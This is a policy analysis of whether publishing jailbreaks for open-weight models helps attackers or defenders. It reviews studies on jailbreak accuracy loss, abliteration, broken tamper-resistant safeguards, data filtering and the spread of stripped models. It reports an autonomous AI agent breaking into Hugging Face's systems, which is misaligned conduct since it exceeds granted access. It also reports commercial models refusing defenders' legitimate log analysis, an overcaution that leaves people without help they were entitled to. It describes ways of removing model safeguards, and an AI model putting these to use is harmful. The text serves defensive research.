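A technique that gets a model to answer but ruins its reasoning gives attackers little. To measure this loss, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, needed questions that a model would refuse but whose answers they could check. They made models treat ordinary mathematics and biology questions as forbidden, jailbroke them, and compared their accuracy with that of the unrestricted models. The tax is

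(B − J) / B,

where B is the original accuracy and J is the accuracy of the answers the jailbreak produces. If accuracy falls from 80 to 40 percent, the tax is 50 percent.

Across eight types of jailbreak, the jailbreak tax (the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken) ranged from almost nothing to 92 percent. It had no clear relationship to how often a jailbreak succeeded, and larger models did not generally lose less accuracy. These results would be reassuring if they still held, because the answers attackers got from a powerful model might be wrong.

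A year later, in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend at Anthropic. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy on average, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7 percent when it could reason at length. Boundary point jailbreaking, the attack on deployed classifiers described earlier, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by 2 percent.

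Differences in method partly explain why the two studies disagree. Many of the jailbreaks in the second study disguised the request in a code, which stronger models were better at reading. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and counted the best result, as a persistent attacker might. Nikolić and colleagues compared different sizes of Llama 3.1, while Zhu and colleagues compared Claude models from several generations. The newer result is the better guide to current models, though it comes from one company's models and from harmless biology questions. The jailbreak tax may persist in longer tasks. In a preliminary test in which the model acted as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40 percent.

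People who hold a model's weights can use existing techniques to jailbreak it with little loss of ability. In Nikolić and colleagues' tests, retraining a model to stop refusing reduced its accuracy only slightly. Dombrowski and colleagues found that retraining lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, but that editing the weights directly had almost no effect. A new prompt jailbreak that preserves a model's abilities is therefore most useful to people who can't change the weights.

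Stripping can have less obvious side effects. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared the investment decisions of ordinary and stripped models. Given the same evidence, the stripped models bet on a rise 7 to 12 percentage points more often and used fewer hedging words, although no model predicted the market better than chance. Someone relying on a stripped model may therefore get overconfident advice.

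Making a model more willing to answer also doesn't give it skills it lacks. Young cites an earlier experiment in which editing a model raised its compliance with unsafe requests from 10 to 47 percent, but raised its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

### What novices achieve with AI models

Trials with people come closer to measuring real harm than tests of models alone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete tasks modeled on the production of a virus. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off.

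Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Too few people succeeded to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The group with AI did get further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

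The benefit was much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Access to AI models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, and those with access beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half.

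They also report that 89.6 percent of the participants with AI had little difficulty with safeguards. This figure counts participants who gave no indication of difficulty, which is weaker evidence than if they had said the safeguards were easy to get past. Still, if most people got what they needed without much trouble, a new jailbreak would have added little for them. Safeguards might matter more in a real plot, where someone has to ask for help with a weapon rather than a test question.

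The two trials compared people who had AI models with people who didn't. Neither measured the effect of a new jailbreak, which would require giving one group an open model and the known ways past its safeguards, and giving another group the same things plus the new technique. The laboratory result suggests that in mid-2025 even generous access to AI did not turn many novices into competent virologists, so a new jailbreak would probably have added even less. But models have improved a great deal since then, and a fraud or cyberattack may not involve any laboratory work.

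### Which attackers gain from a new technique

The marginal argument applies to people who can run and alter the weights. A new technique can be worth more to the many attackers who have less access.

| Attacker's access | What they can do already | What a new prompt jailbreak adds | What a new removal method adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the weights | Strip the model by known methods or use a stripped copy | Usually a little convenience | Little, unless known methods fail or damage the model |
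| Uses a hosted copy of an open model | Try known prompts or change hosts | Possibly access to a model too large to run privately | Nothing directly, unless someone hosts the stripped version |
| Targets a product built on the model | Try known prompts on that product | Possibly a lot, until the deployer responds | Nothing directly |

In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with only 0.3 percent of direct requests for harmful help. Compliance rose to as much as 99.4 percent with a prompt-type technique that reused the same short text. This large increase represents the gain for an attacker who knows no other technique. The gain might be close to zero for someone who can already remove the model's safeguards.

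Few people can run the largest models at home. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast. The few hundred dollars that retraining costs probably won't stop an attacker who can pay for the hardware to run such a model, but the attacker may not know how to retrain it. A prompt jailbreak would help attackers who lack that skill.

Most other people would have to use a copy that someone else hosts, and they can't alter its weights. Prompt jailbreaks therefore matter more to them, but whether a jailbreak works depends on the host. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the developer's hosted copy, which had a filter, and a third party's, which didn't. A jailbreak that the filter blocks might still work on the unfiltered copy. If a host already offers a model stripped of its safeguards, its customers don't need a jailbreak.

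Someone attacking a product can't switch to a stripped model on their own computer. If they want a bank's assistant to reveal customer data or misuse its access to accounts, they have to attack that assistant. A new prompt jailbreak can give them something they didn't have, but publishing it also warns deployers who want to stop them.

Reliability also matters more to some attackers than to others. If a known jailbreak works half the time and each attempt is independent, five attempts give a 97 percent chance of at least one answer. An attacker with a private copy of the model can retry freely, so a technique that always works saves only a few minutes. On a hosted service, however, each failed attempt may alert the operator. Reliability matters more for long tasks too. If a model must comply with 20 requests in a row and the attacker can't retry, a success rate of 95 percent per request gives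 a 36 percent chance of finishing, while 99.4 percent gives an 89 percent chance.

### When lower cost or skill counts as uplift

A jailbreak technique may add nothing for experts and still help many other people. Suppose that 1,000 people want to misuse a model but only 50 have the skill to strip its safeguards. If a researcher publishes a simple tool that 400 of them can use, including those 50, then 350 more people can misuse the model, even though the tool gives the original 50 no new abilities. Reducing the cost and skill that misuse requires is a form of uplift, and judging a publication only by what it offers experts would miss this.

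But the right comparison is with the easiest alternative. If those 400 people can already download a copy of the model from someone who has removed the safeguards, the new tool gives them almost nothing. One skilled person can do the work and share the result, so how many people are able to remove the safeguards matters less than whether anyone has done so and released the copy.

The easiest alternative to a new jailbreak is a copy of the model with its safeguards already removed, which can take time to appear. Hadley reports that people have removed the safeguards from large open models within days of release, so a tool published in those first days may bring misuse forward only slightly. But if a model resists every known method, the first technique that works could bring misuse forward by months or years, and the first copy without safeguards would let people with no skill misuse the model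 too.

Hadley objects to judging uplift by whether a single answer makes an attack possible. Small pieces of advice and encouragement can add up over a long conversation, especially for someone who is radicalising alone. This is a good reason to worry about people having any capable model that never refuses, but a weaker reason to withhold another jailbreak when they can already use such a model, because they can have the same conversation either way.

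## Experiments on whether published attacks lead to stronger open models

The main argument for publishing jailbreaks is that defenders learn from them. They could use a published attack to build filters, expose safeguards that don't work, train the next model or decide whether to release it. Experiments have mostly tested whether defenders can use a known attack for one of these purposes. They provide less evidence about whether publication was necessary, since defenders might have learned as much from a private report.

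### Filters for hosted models and deployers

Defenders can do the most with an attack when they control access to the model. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well an operator could defend against six jailbreak strategies after seeing one successful example of each. A language model wrote up to a thousand variations on each strategy, and the researchers used these to retrain the classifier that checks users' prompts.

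Across three models, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by 99.6 percent. It cut the success rate of attacks using modified strategies, which it had not seen, by 93.6 percent. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

These figures are probably optimistic for a real service. The researchers generated the test attacks in advance, but real attackers would keep adapting to the new filter. They also assumed that the operator could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes experience with deployed classifiers, warns that relying only on automated tests can produce defences that fit those tests too closely, so people still have to attack the system regularly. Retraining a classifier could plausibly take days, but Anthropic needed about two weeks to produce the one for Claude Fable 5.

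Two of the three models that Peng and colleagues protected had open weights, so others who deploy open-weight models could use the same method. The method does nothing about private copies. It also doesn't require publishing the prompts, because whoever finds a jailbreak can send a few examples to the operator. The case for publication is stronger when many companies run the model and the finder can't identify them all. Even then, the finder could announce the problem publicly and share the examples privately with companies that make filters.

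### Re-testing safeguards that claimed to last

Private copies of an open-weight model need a safeguard that survives changes to the weights. By 2024, several groups claimed to have built one. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-tested two of these safeguards.

The first, RepNoise, disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful material. Its developers reported that a protected model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after an attacker had retrained it on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The second, TAR, tries to suppress weapons-related knowledge and simulates attacks during training to make the suppression last. Its developers reported that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of retraining, each step being one update of the weights. They tested it against 28 variations of attack, and *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards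 for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) calls it the first method to prove robust under the testing they considered.

Qi and colleagues reproduced the published results, but the results depended on narrow test conditions. RepNoise's test code always presented the retraining examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. In two of the three main settings, the worst run left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

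TAR had similar problems. Its developers had reported that two attacks failed completely and a third partly succeeded. When Qi and colleagues repeated each of the three five times, the most successful runs raised the model's accuracy on a test of hazardous biology from about 25 percent, the level of random guessing, to over 60 percent, close to the original model's score. An early version of the protected model also scored above 45 percent without any retraining when the researchers presented the questions in an ordinary chat format.

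With both safeguards, retraining on harmless or unrelated material restored much of the lost ability. This suggests the safeguards had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

TAR's developers had also averaged their results over all 28 attacks, although they knew that one kind of retraining, used in two of the 28, largely broke the safeguard. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25 percent and two raised it to 60 percent, the average would be 27.5 percent. The safeguard would look successful even though an attacker needs only one method that works.

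Some of the original claims held up. TAR made certain kinds of retraining less reliable, and Qi and colleagues accept that such safeguards may make attacks take more effort in some cases. A newer version of TAR fixed the weakness to chat formatting but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

Outsiders could find these problems because the developers had released their models, code and data. For instance, RepNoise's code used examples in a fixed order, a detail that a summary of results would probably have left out. Qi and colleagues also consulted the original developers and published their own code. They mostly used ordinary retraining and did not need a new jailbreak, so the benefit came from openness about the defences and about standard attack methods.

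Publishing the attacks also carried little risk. Both protected models were modified versions of Llama models that anyone could already download without the extra safeguard, so breaking them gave attackers little. It also gave policymakers a reason not to rely on the safeguards. The risk would be greater if a developer released a powerful model only in its protected form.

Other defences also show a gap between developers' claims and outside tests. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim their defences resist retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while the most that outside testers had confirmed was resistance to several hundred steps. Many of the original tests also cover only one kind of attack. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, argues that testing safeguards only against retraining is incomplete, because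 people who run a model themselves can manipulate it in other ways that take fewer resources.

### Training against a known attack

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM, a safeguard meant to ruin a model's general abilities if someone retrains it for harm. They used abliteration and a simple prompt-based technique instead of retraining the models. Both techniques were well known, but nobody had systematically tried them on these safeguards. Attack success rates rose from mostly below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent, depending on the model, the safeguard and the test questions.

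TAR did offer some protection. Abliteration succeeded on 26 percent of one set of harmful requests against a model with TAR, compared with 73 percent with SEAM and 85 percent with neither. The researchers counted the attack as successful on a request if any of up to 96 variations worked. This overstates how often a single attempt succeeds, but an attacker with a private copy of the model can make many attempts.

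Kuo and colleagues then included abliteration in training so that the model learned to resist it. This reduced the success rates of the two attacks, alone and combined, by 10 to 20 percent. Developers can therefore learn from a known attack, but this is a small improvement against attacks they knew about in advance.

Defending against a published attack helps only if attackers can't switch to another method. Blocking nine out of ten known attacks does little to stop someone willing to try the tenth. Casper and colleagues note that existing defences of this kind train against a narrow class of attacks. They suggest that training against a wider variety might produce more general resistance, which would make each published attack more valuable to defenders. But they also say that some kinds of knowledge may be impossible to remove thoroughly after the main training.

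### Filtering dangerous material out of training data

Repeated failures of this kind led some researchers to try to stop models from learning dangerous material in the first place. The UK AI Security Institute's tenfold figure for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a classifier then checked some of them so that harmless ones could stay. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

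The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Retraining on harmless text quickly undid the defences used for comparison but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

Dombrowski and colleagues used a measure in which jailbreaks raise a model's compliance and filtering lowers its accuracy. A filtered model may still lose its safeguards, but its answers then reveal less that is dangerous. Filtering therefore reduces the harm from jailbreaks that nobody has discovered yet, and developers can benefit from it without reading about each new jailbreak.

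A filtered model could still answer questions when the researchers supplied the relevant text, as a web search might. Combining filtering with another defence helped, but no combination withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied text. Filtering seems to work better for removing specific knowledge than for preventing general tendencies, such as producing toxic language or complying with harmful requests.

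O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many, because an attacker who can run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. Good training material may be harder to get. The dataset and tests they used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge cost over $200,000 to make. They released their code and models but, as a precaution, withheld the text their filter had removed as dangerous. That seems sensible, since the text could help someone teach the dangerous knowledge back to the model.

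A later study, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), suggests that removing individual tokens from training data could work better than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest token-filtered model did only as well on medical text as a model trained on unfiltered data with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The advantage grew with model size, and the filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions.

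Even the largest of these models was far smaller than leading open-weight ones, and medicine may be easier to separate from other subjects than hacking is from computer security. Casper and colleagues list such overlapping skills as an open problem. They also note that the filtering OpenAI tried on gpt-oss was ineffective, so results may depend heavily on how a developer does the filtering.

### Using attacks to decide what to release

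The UK AI Security Institute considers training-data curation and full-access audits the two most important measures for open-weight models. In a full-access audit, evaluators with access to the weights test how dangerous the model could become after malicious changes. The institute is less positive about current tamper-resistant training, which attackers can undo in minutes with a few dozen examples. It describes these ratings as its researchers' best guesses. It also helped carry out the O'Brien study, so its support for data filtering is not independent evidence.

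Audits depend on known attacks, but a shortage of attacks may not be what limits audits. Casper and colleagues identify 16 open technical challenges for open-weight models in five areas. A newly published attack would help with some of these challenges much more than others.

| Area | Challenges | What a newly published attack could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Curating training data | 3 | A test of whether filtered knowledge can return |
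| Tamper-resistant training | 3 | Another attack to train against |
| Evaluating models under tampering | 4 | A better test, if existing attacks miss the weakness |
| Releasing models in stages | 3 | Little, unless it changes the decision to proceed |
| Tracing models after release | 3 | Nothing directly |

One evaluation challenge is finding out which attacks testers need and which are redundant. Many developers may not have been using the attacks they already had. When the paper appeared in March 2026, its authors knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarially retraining it before release. Another jailbreak paper would do little to help a developer that doesn't run such tests.

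This may be changing. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues, with contributors from the Chinese developer Z.AI, published a framework that treats worst-case tests of malicious retraining as necessary before release. Like Qi and colleagues, they warn that poor tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are, and they ask developers to allow for this uncertainty. They recommend suspending or postponing the release of models that cross the framework's limits for unacceptable risk, and restricted or staged release for less serious cases.

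The framework's example of staged release is GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, broader access followed, and the weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete. At least one developer's written guidance therefore draws on research into broken safeguards, though it is harder to tell whether any particular paper has changed a decision. Because the framework relies on a body of published research, it is better evidence for publishing general findings than for releasing the code behind each new attack.

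### Which jailbreak papers teach defenders something

In a 2025 essay for ICLR Blogposts, Javier Rando argued that most new jailbreak papers are no longer valuable to researchers. He compared them to entries in ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which teams competed for slightly higher scores, because a typical paper exploits a well-known weakness a little more successfully. He also pointed out that researchers still test robustness with an influential early attack rather than its marginally better successors.

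He proposes three criteria for a paper that deserves a place at a major conference:

- It should reveal a weakness in a model or defence that someone claims is robust.
- It should not merely vary a known weakness, for example with a new fictional scenario or encoding, or make a small change to get around a patch for one specific attack.
- It should explore new kinds of threat as models change, such as attacks on systems that combine text with images or act as agents.

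By default, he thinks, researchers should avoid working on new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason.

Rando also collected replies from colleagues. Some said researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should help judge it. He agreed, but thought reflecting before starting a project would still help. Others argued that even incremental papers train people and build a community that may later make breakthroughs. He largely accepted this too, but wanted those people to work on more promising problems where possible.

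Another reply was that AI systems are becoming harder to break. Rando attributes most of this progress to the many layers of protection around closed systems and says that the worst-case problem remains unsolved. His point is especially relevant to open-weight models because a person with a private copy can remove those layers.

The experiments mostly support his distinction. Kuo and colleagues used familiar attacks, but their paper meets the first criterion because it tested safeguards that were supposed to be durable. Peng and colleagues' results weaken the case for publishing minor variations. These variations help train a filter, but a language model can produce a thousand from one example.

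Rando's criteria address a paper's scientific value but not the danger of publishing it, and the two may increase together. The first successful attack on a powerful model with a durable safeguard would teach defenders a great deal, but it could also let attackers do something they couldn't do before. Researchers may therefore have the most reason to withhold code for the papers that best meet Rando's criteria.

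### Measuring robustness with private attacks

Deployers still need to know which models resist jailbreaks, even if they don't need to know how to carry them out. The MLCommons benchmark, which Maple and colleagues published in October 2026, tries to provide this information while keeping its attacks private. It starts with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. The testers send each request to a model in plain form and again in versions altered by jailbreak techniques, and automated graders judge the answers. The main measure is

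resilience gap = safe-response rate without attacks − safe-response rate under attack.

If 90 percent of a model's answers are safe without attacks and 70 percent are safe under attack, the gap is 20 percentage points.

The average gap for the eight open-weight models was 7.57 points, but the three smaller models averaged about 21. If all eight count equally, the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues say these models might be robust, but might also have misunderstood the altered requests or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. Grading errors could also explain the result. The benchmark covers only single text prompts, so even a robust result does not show how easily someone could strip the model's safeguards.

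Keeping the attacks private limits misuse and also protects the benchmark. If the prompts were public, a developer could raise a model's score by training it to refuse those prompts, without making it more robust in general. JailbreakBench, an older benchmark, instead requires people who submit attacks to release them so that others can reproduce the results.

Answering questions about an earlier version, MLCommons says that keeping attack strings private follows "cybersecurity norms". The comparison is loose, because security researchers usually withhold details until a fix is available, whereas MLCommons intends to keep its test material protected.

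This secrecy makes the results harder to check. Outsiders can read about the scoring rules and the graders' error rates, but they can't rerun the test, and only approved reviewers can examine the answers to find out why some models did better under attack. One of MLCommons' member organisations has reviewed the attack code, but that review was less independent than Qi and colleagues' examination of RepNoise and TAR. A mistake like the fixed order of examples could go unnoticed in a private benchmark until an auditor happened to look for it.

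Grading errors make such checks important. For the earlier version, MLCommons reported a false-safe rate of 17.1 percent and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7 percent. If these are the shares of unsafe and safe answers that the grader misjudged, a true gap of 20 points would appear as only about 11. The new version's error rate is still above its target. Partly for this reason, Maple and colleagues haven't published each model's results by kind of harm, which would be more useful to a deployer than an overall grade.

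The published results can help a company choose a model, and they show that role-play attacks were among the most effective. They are less useful for building a filter, because the method that Peng and colleagues tested needs at least one working example of each attack.

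## Observations of how stripped open models spread and are used

Experiments can measure what people could do with a published technique, but how many people use it, and for what, depends on who turns it into a convenient tool and who shares the results. The clearest record is for abliteration, which went from a research finding in 2024 to an automated tool in late 2025.

### From a research finding to an automated tool

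In June 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a chat model's refusals depend largely on one simple feature of its internal activity. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how others used this finding to develop abliteration, which edits a model so that the feature no longer appears. People were already stripping models by retraining them on harmful examples, or on conversations with the refusals removed. Abliteration costs less because it needs no retraining.

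10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) surveys the main public repository for AI models from January 2024 to early March 2026. According to 10a Labs, stripping a model required a working knowledge of its internals until November 2025, when an independent developer released a tool that automated the job. In the tool's first month, people used it to make 132 stripped models, more than half of all the stripped models that appeared that month.

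An average of about 89 newly stripped models a month had appeared over the previous 22 months, and the average rose to about 338 over the next four and a half months. The number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. About half of the tool's users made only one model, compared with 69 to 75 percent of those who relied on retraining, so the tool seems to have brought in people who went on to make more.

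The rise from 89 to 338 new models a month probably overstates the tool's effect. The tool accounted for 54 percent of new models in early 2026, so people apparently made about 155 a month in other ways, well above the old average. Some of the tool's users would presumably have chosen another method if it hadn't existed. However, 10a Labs could not tell how people made about a fifth of the models, and some of those may also have come from the tool.

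### How many stripped models there are

The published totals differ widely, mostly because researchers counted different things. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the same repository for words people use to advertise missing safeguards. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, gives the number of models with the abliteration label.

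| Source | Period | What the total includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | Models without effective safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Up to September 9, 2025 | Entries whose names or descriptions matched the search terms | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Newly stripped models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Same period | Compressed copies of stripped models | 8,164 |
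| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Models labelled as abliterated | Over 6,000 |

The largest total is the least useful for judging jailbreaks. Its most popular model, with over 19 million downloads, is an ordinary base model that its developer released without safeguards, so there were none to remove. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", a label that doesn't necessarily mean anyone removed a model's safeguards. 10a Labs used an AI model to sort the entries and did not check its accuracy against human judgments. The growth is harder to dispute, since NPR's figure for 2024 was about 600 abliterated models, a tenth of the number in May 2026.

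Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of stripped models, about as many as one popular ordinary model had. The stripped models made up roughly 0.4 percent of everything on the repository. Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users, because someone who runs a model on several rented servers may download it each time, while copies passed between friends aren't counted.

New stripped models tended to follow major open releases. Sokhansanj found that the first surge followed releases in mid-2023, about a year before the refusal paper, and that growth slowed in 2025, when fewer notable models came out. Hobbyists have stripped some large models within days of their release. Businesses also release stripped models. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes a Californian startup that launched a stripped version of GLM-5.3 the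 month after Z.ai released the original.

Most of these models are small. 10a Labs found that 41 percent had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good laptop. The strongest open-weight models are hundreds of times larger. A rising count therefore mainly reflects more choice among small models, and one stripped copy of a leading model could matter more than a thousand small ones.

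### Copies and repository rules

After someone strips a model, other people compress it to run on cheaper hardware and post the copies under their own accounts. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 such copies for each original. The copies appear in several formats and on more than one repository, so removing the original leaves them in place. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that a third of the models they identified had spread to at least one of five other platforms.

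Three accounts produced 52 percent of the compressed copies, which suggests that a repository could achieve more by acting against those accounts than by pursuing the more than a thousand original producers. One of the three has since disappeared from the repository, along with its models. 10a Labs says that copies still circulate, but does not say how many of that account's 936 models are available elsewhere.

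It's also unclear how much people rely on compressed copies. Sokhansanj found that they made up nearly half of the entries but only a tenth of the downloads. Yet one account had more than a fifth of all downloads, and 10a Labs lists that account as the largest source of compressed copies. These findings are hard to reconcile, and the labelling is probably wrong, since Sokhansanj inferred compression from descriptions and did not inspect the files.

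Closing large accounts might only move the models elsewhere. When one platform banned image models that imitate real people, its users organised to save them by downloading them and re-uploading them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

Hugging Face has tightened its rules under pressure from Australia's online safety regulator. eSafety (2025) announced that all account holders must now take steps to minimise the risk that people will use their uploaded models to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), a third-party archive of the policy, shows that they must do this before uploading a model. The policy also restricts content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code".

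These clauses cover particular harms but not the removal of refusals itself. A stripped general-purpose model could help with any of these harms or with none, and its uploader can say it is for research. Lin and colleagues reported in 2025 that the company acted against such models only after users complained. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion, so a complaint about an especially dangerous model could draw attention to it.

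Enforcement looks weak even where the harm is plain. *Unmoderated by Design* (AI Forensics, 2026) found that seven of nine leading image models on the site produced an undressed version of a person in a test picture after one simple request, with no jailbreak. Brandstätter (2026) reported that in July the European Commission was examining the findings. A repository that misses such direct violations by image models is unlikely to police stripped language models, whose purpose is more ambiguous.

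GitHub told the Financial Times that it prohibits content that directly supports active attacks but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value (The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026)). The security community came to accept the publication of software exploits for much the same reason, which could also justify allowing tools that strip safeguards from models.

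### What people build with stripped models

10a Labs also looked for publicly shared programs that use stripped models and found 1,643. General chatbots made up 37 percent, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each made up 16 percent. The AI classifier labeled 411 programs, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers had designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or similar purposes. The rest could serve good or bad ends.

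These are counts of programs rather than crimes. Many of the programs probably have hardly any users, because people had bookmarked them about seven times each on average. But some reach people without technical skills, since 110 of them connect to a popular messaging app, where anyone can message the model as they would any other contact.

Developers created about 30 of these programs a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, months before the automated tool came out, so the tool did not start it. 10a Labs attributes the acceleration to software that made models easier to install. If that is right, a shortage of stripped models wasn't holding developers back, and a further increase in supply may not have led to much more use.

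One developer, for example, offered two hacking tools, including a malware generator, both built on the same existing stripped model. The developer had added instructions and an interface but had not altered the model further. A developer who already has an adequate stripped model gains nothing from a new way to make one.

Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications running on models without effective safeguards, for purposes including erotic role-play, hacking help and writing malicious code. One reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

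### Which methods appear in known misuse

Tech Against Terrorism tracks real plots and attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. By July 2026, its tracker listed more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The cases aren't limited to open-weight models or jailbreaks, and a link to a death doesn't mean that the attack would have failed without AI. The tracker shows that violent people use these tools, but not how often they needed to defeat a safeguard.

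People planning mass violence don't always need a stripped model. NPR notes that some have used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place. This fits the test results in which ordinary models often helped a user who claimed to be doing research.

Other reports do point to stripped models. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit that NPR cites, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. Nobody has shown whether the person did so, whether the answer was correct, or how the model lost its safeguards.

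The AI security company Alice found a more direct trace of published research on a cybercrime forum. One user asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended the automated abliteration tool, which builds on the 2024 finding. The public account ends with that recommendation, so whether the first user tried the tool is unclear.

Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings related to uncensored models, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots and gave them working scripts. It is much harder to establish whether the ideas originally came from papers, hobbyists or the members themselves.

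Child abuse material is the best-documented harm involving downloaded models. eSafety says that Australian users downloaded models and used them to create such material, including depictions of real children and of survivors of abuse. The regulator doesn't indicate that anyone used a published jailbreak, and the AI Forensics test suggests that many image models wouldn't require one.

None of these accounts describes misuse that was traced to a newly published jailbreak prompt. Stripped models, ready-made tools and ordinary requests appear more often. This is consistent with attackers preferring the easiest method, but a handful of reports from organisations looking for different things can't establish how common each method is.

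### Legitimate uses

People also have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Defenders need to examine malware and imitate attackers, and both can trigger safeguards meant to stop misuse. In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Its staff asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack logs, but every model they tried refused, according to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026). They completed the analysis with an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on their own machines. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agent was one of its own test systems, which it had deliberately run without its usual safety filters.

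That model was an ordinary release, not a stripped one. The episode is good evidence that excessive refusals can hurt defenders at a bad moment, but weaker evidence that defenders need models with no safeguards.

Others do want stripped models specifically. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, told NPR that police might use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. The Californian startup sells its service to defenders, and a co-founder says it lets them "move as fast as possible". The startup had not yet introduced robust identity checks, so it could not reliably confirm that its customers were defenders. SC Media reports that some security companies find stripped models useful for advanced testing, while others prefer to retrain an existing model for the task.

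The developer of the automated tool told NPR that AI models are tools, much like search engines, and that a few companies shouldn't decide what everyone may ask. He argues that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, their advantage will become permanent. This argument supports letting people have stripped models in general, but it does less to justify publishing each new way of making them, because defenders, like attackers, can already use existing copies.

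### What observers miss

Nobody else sees what people do with a model on their own computer, where it can run without an internet connection. AI companies can report misuse of the services they run, so their threat reports concentrate on hosted models. If users moved from hosted to private models, reported misuse could fall even if the total amount of misuse stayed the same.

Court cases fill part of the gap, but they reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only people whom prosecutors charged. The automated tool was barely a year old at the end of 2026, so an absence of convictions involving it would be very weak evidence that criminals weren't using it.

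Attackers may also hide their best techniques. An online essay, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, models an attacker who has found a jailbreak and can use it now or save it for a more capable model. The chance that it still works halves every h months, and its value grows by one unit every τ months, the time it takes for models' capabilities to double. The expected value of waiting Δ months is

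(1 + Δ/τ) × 2^(−Δ/h),

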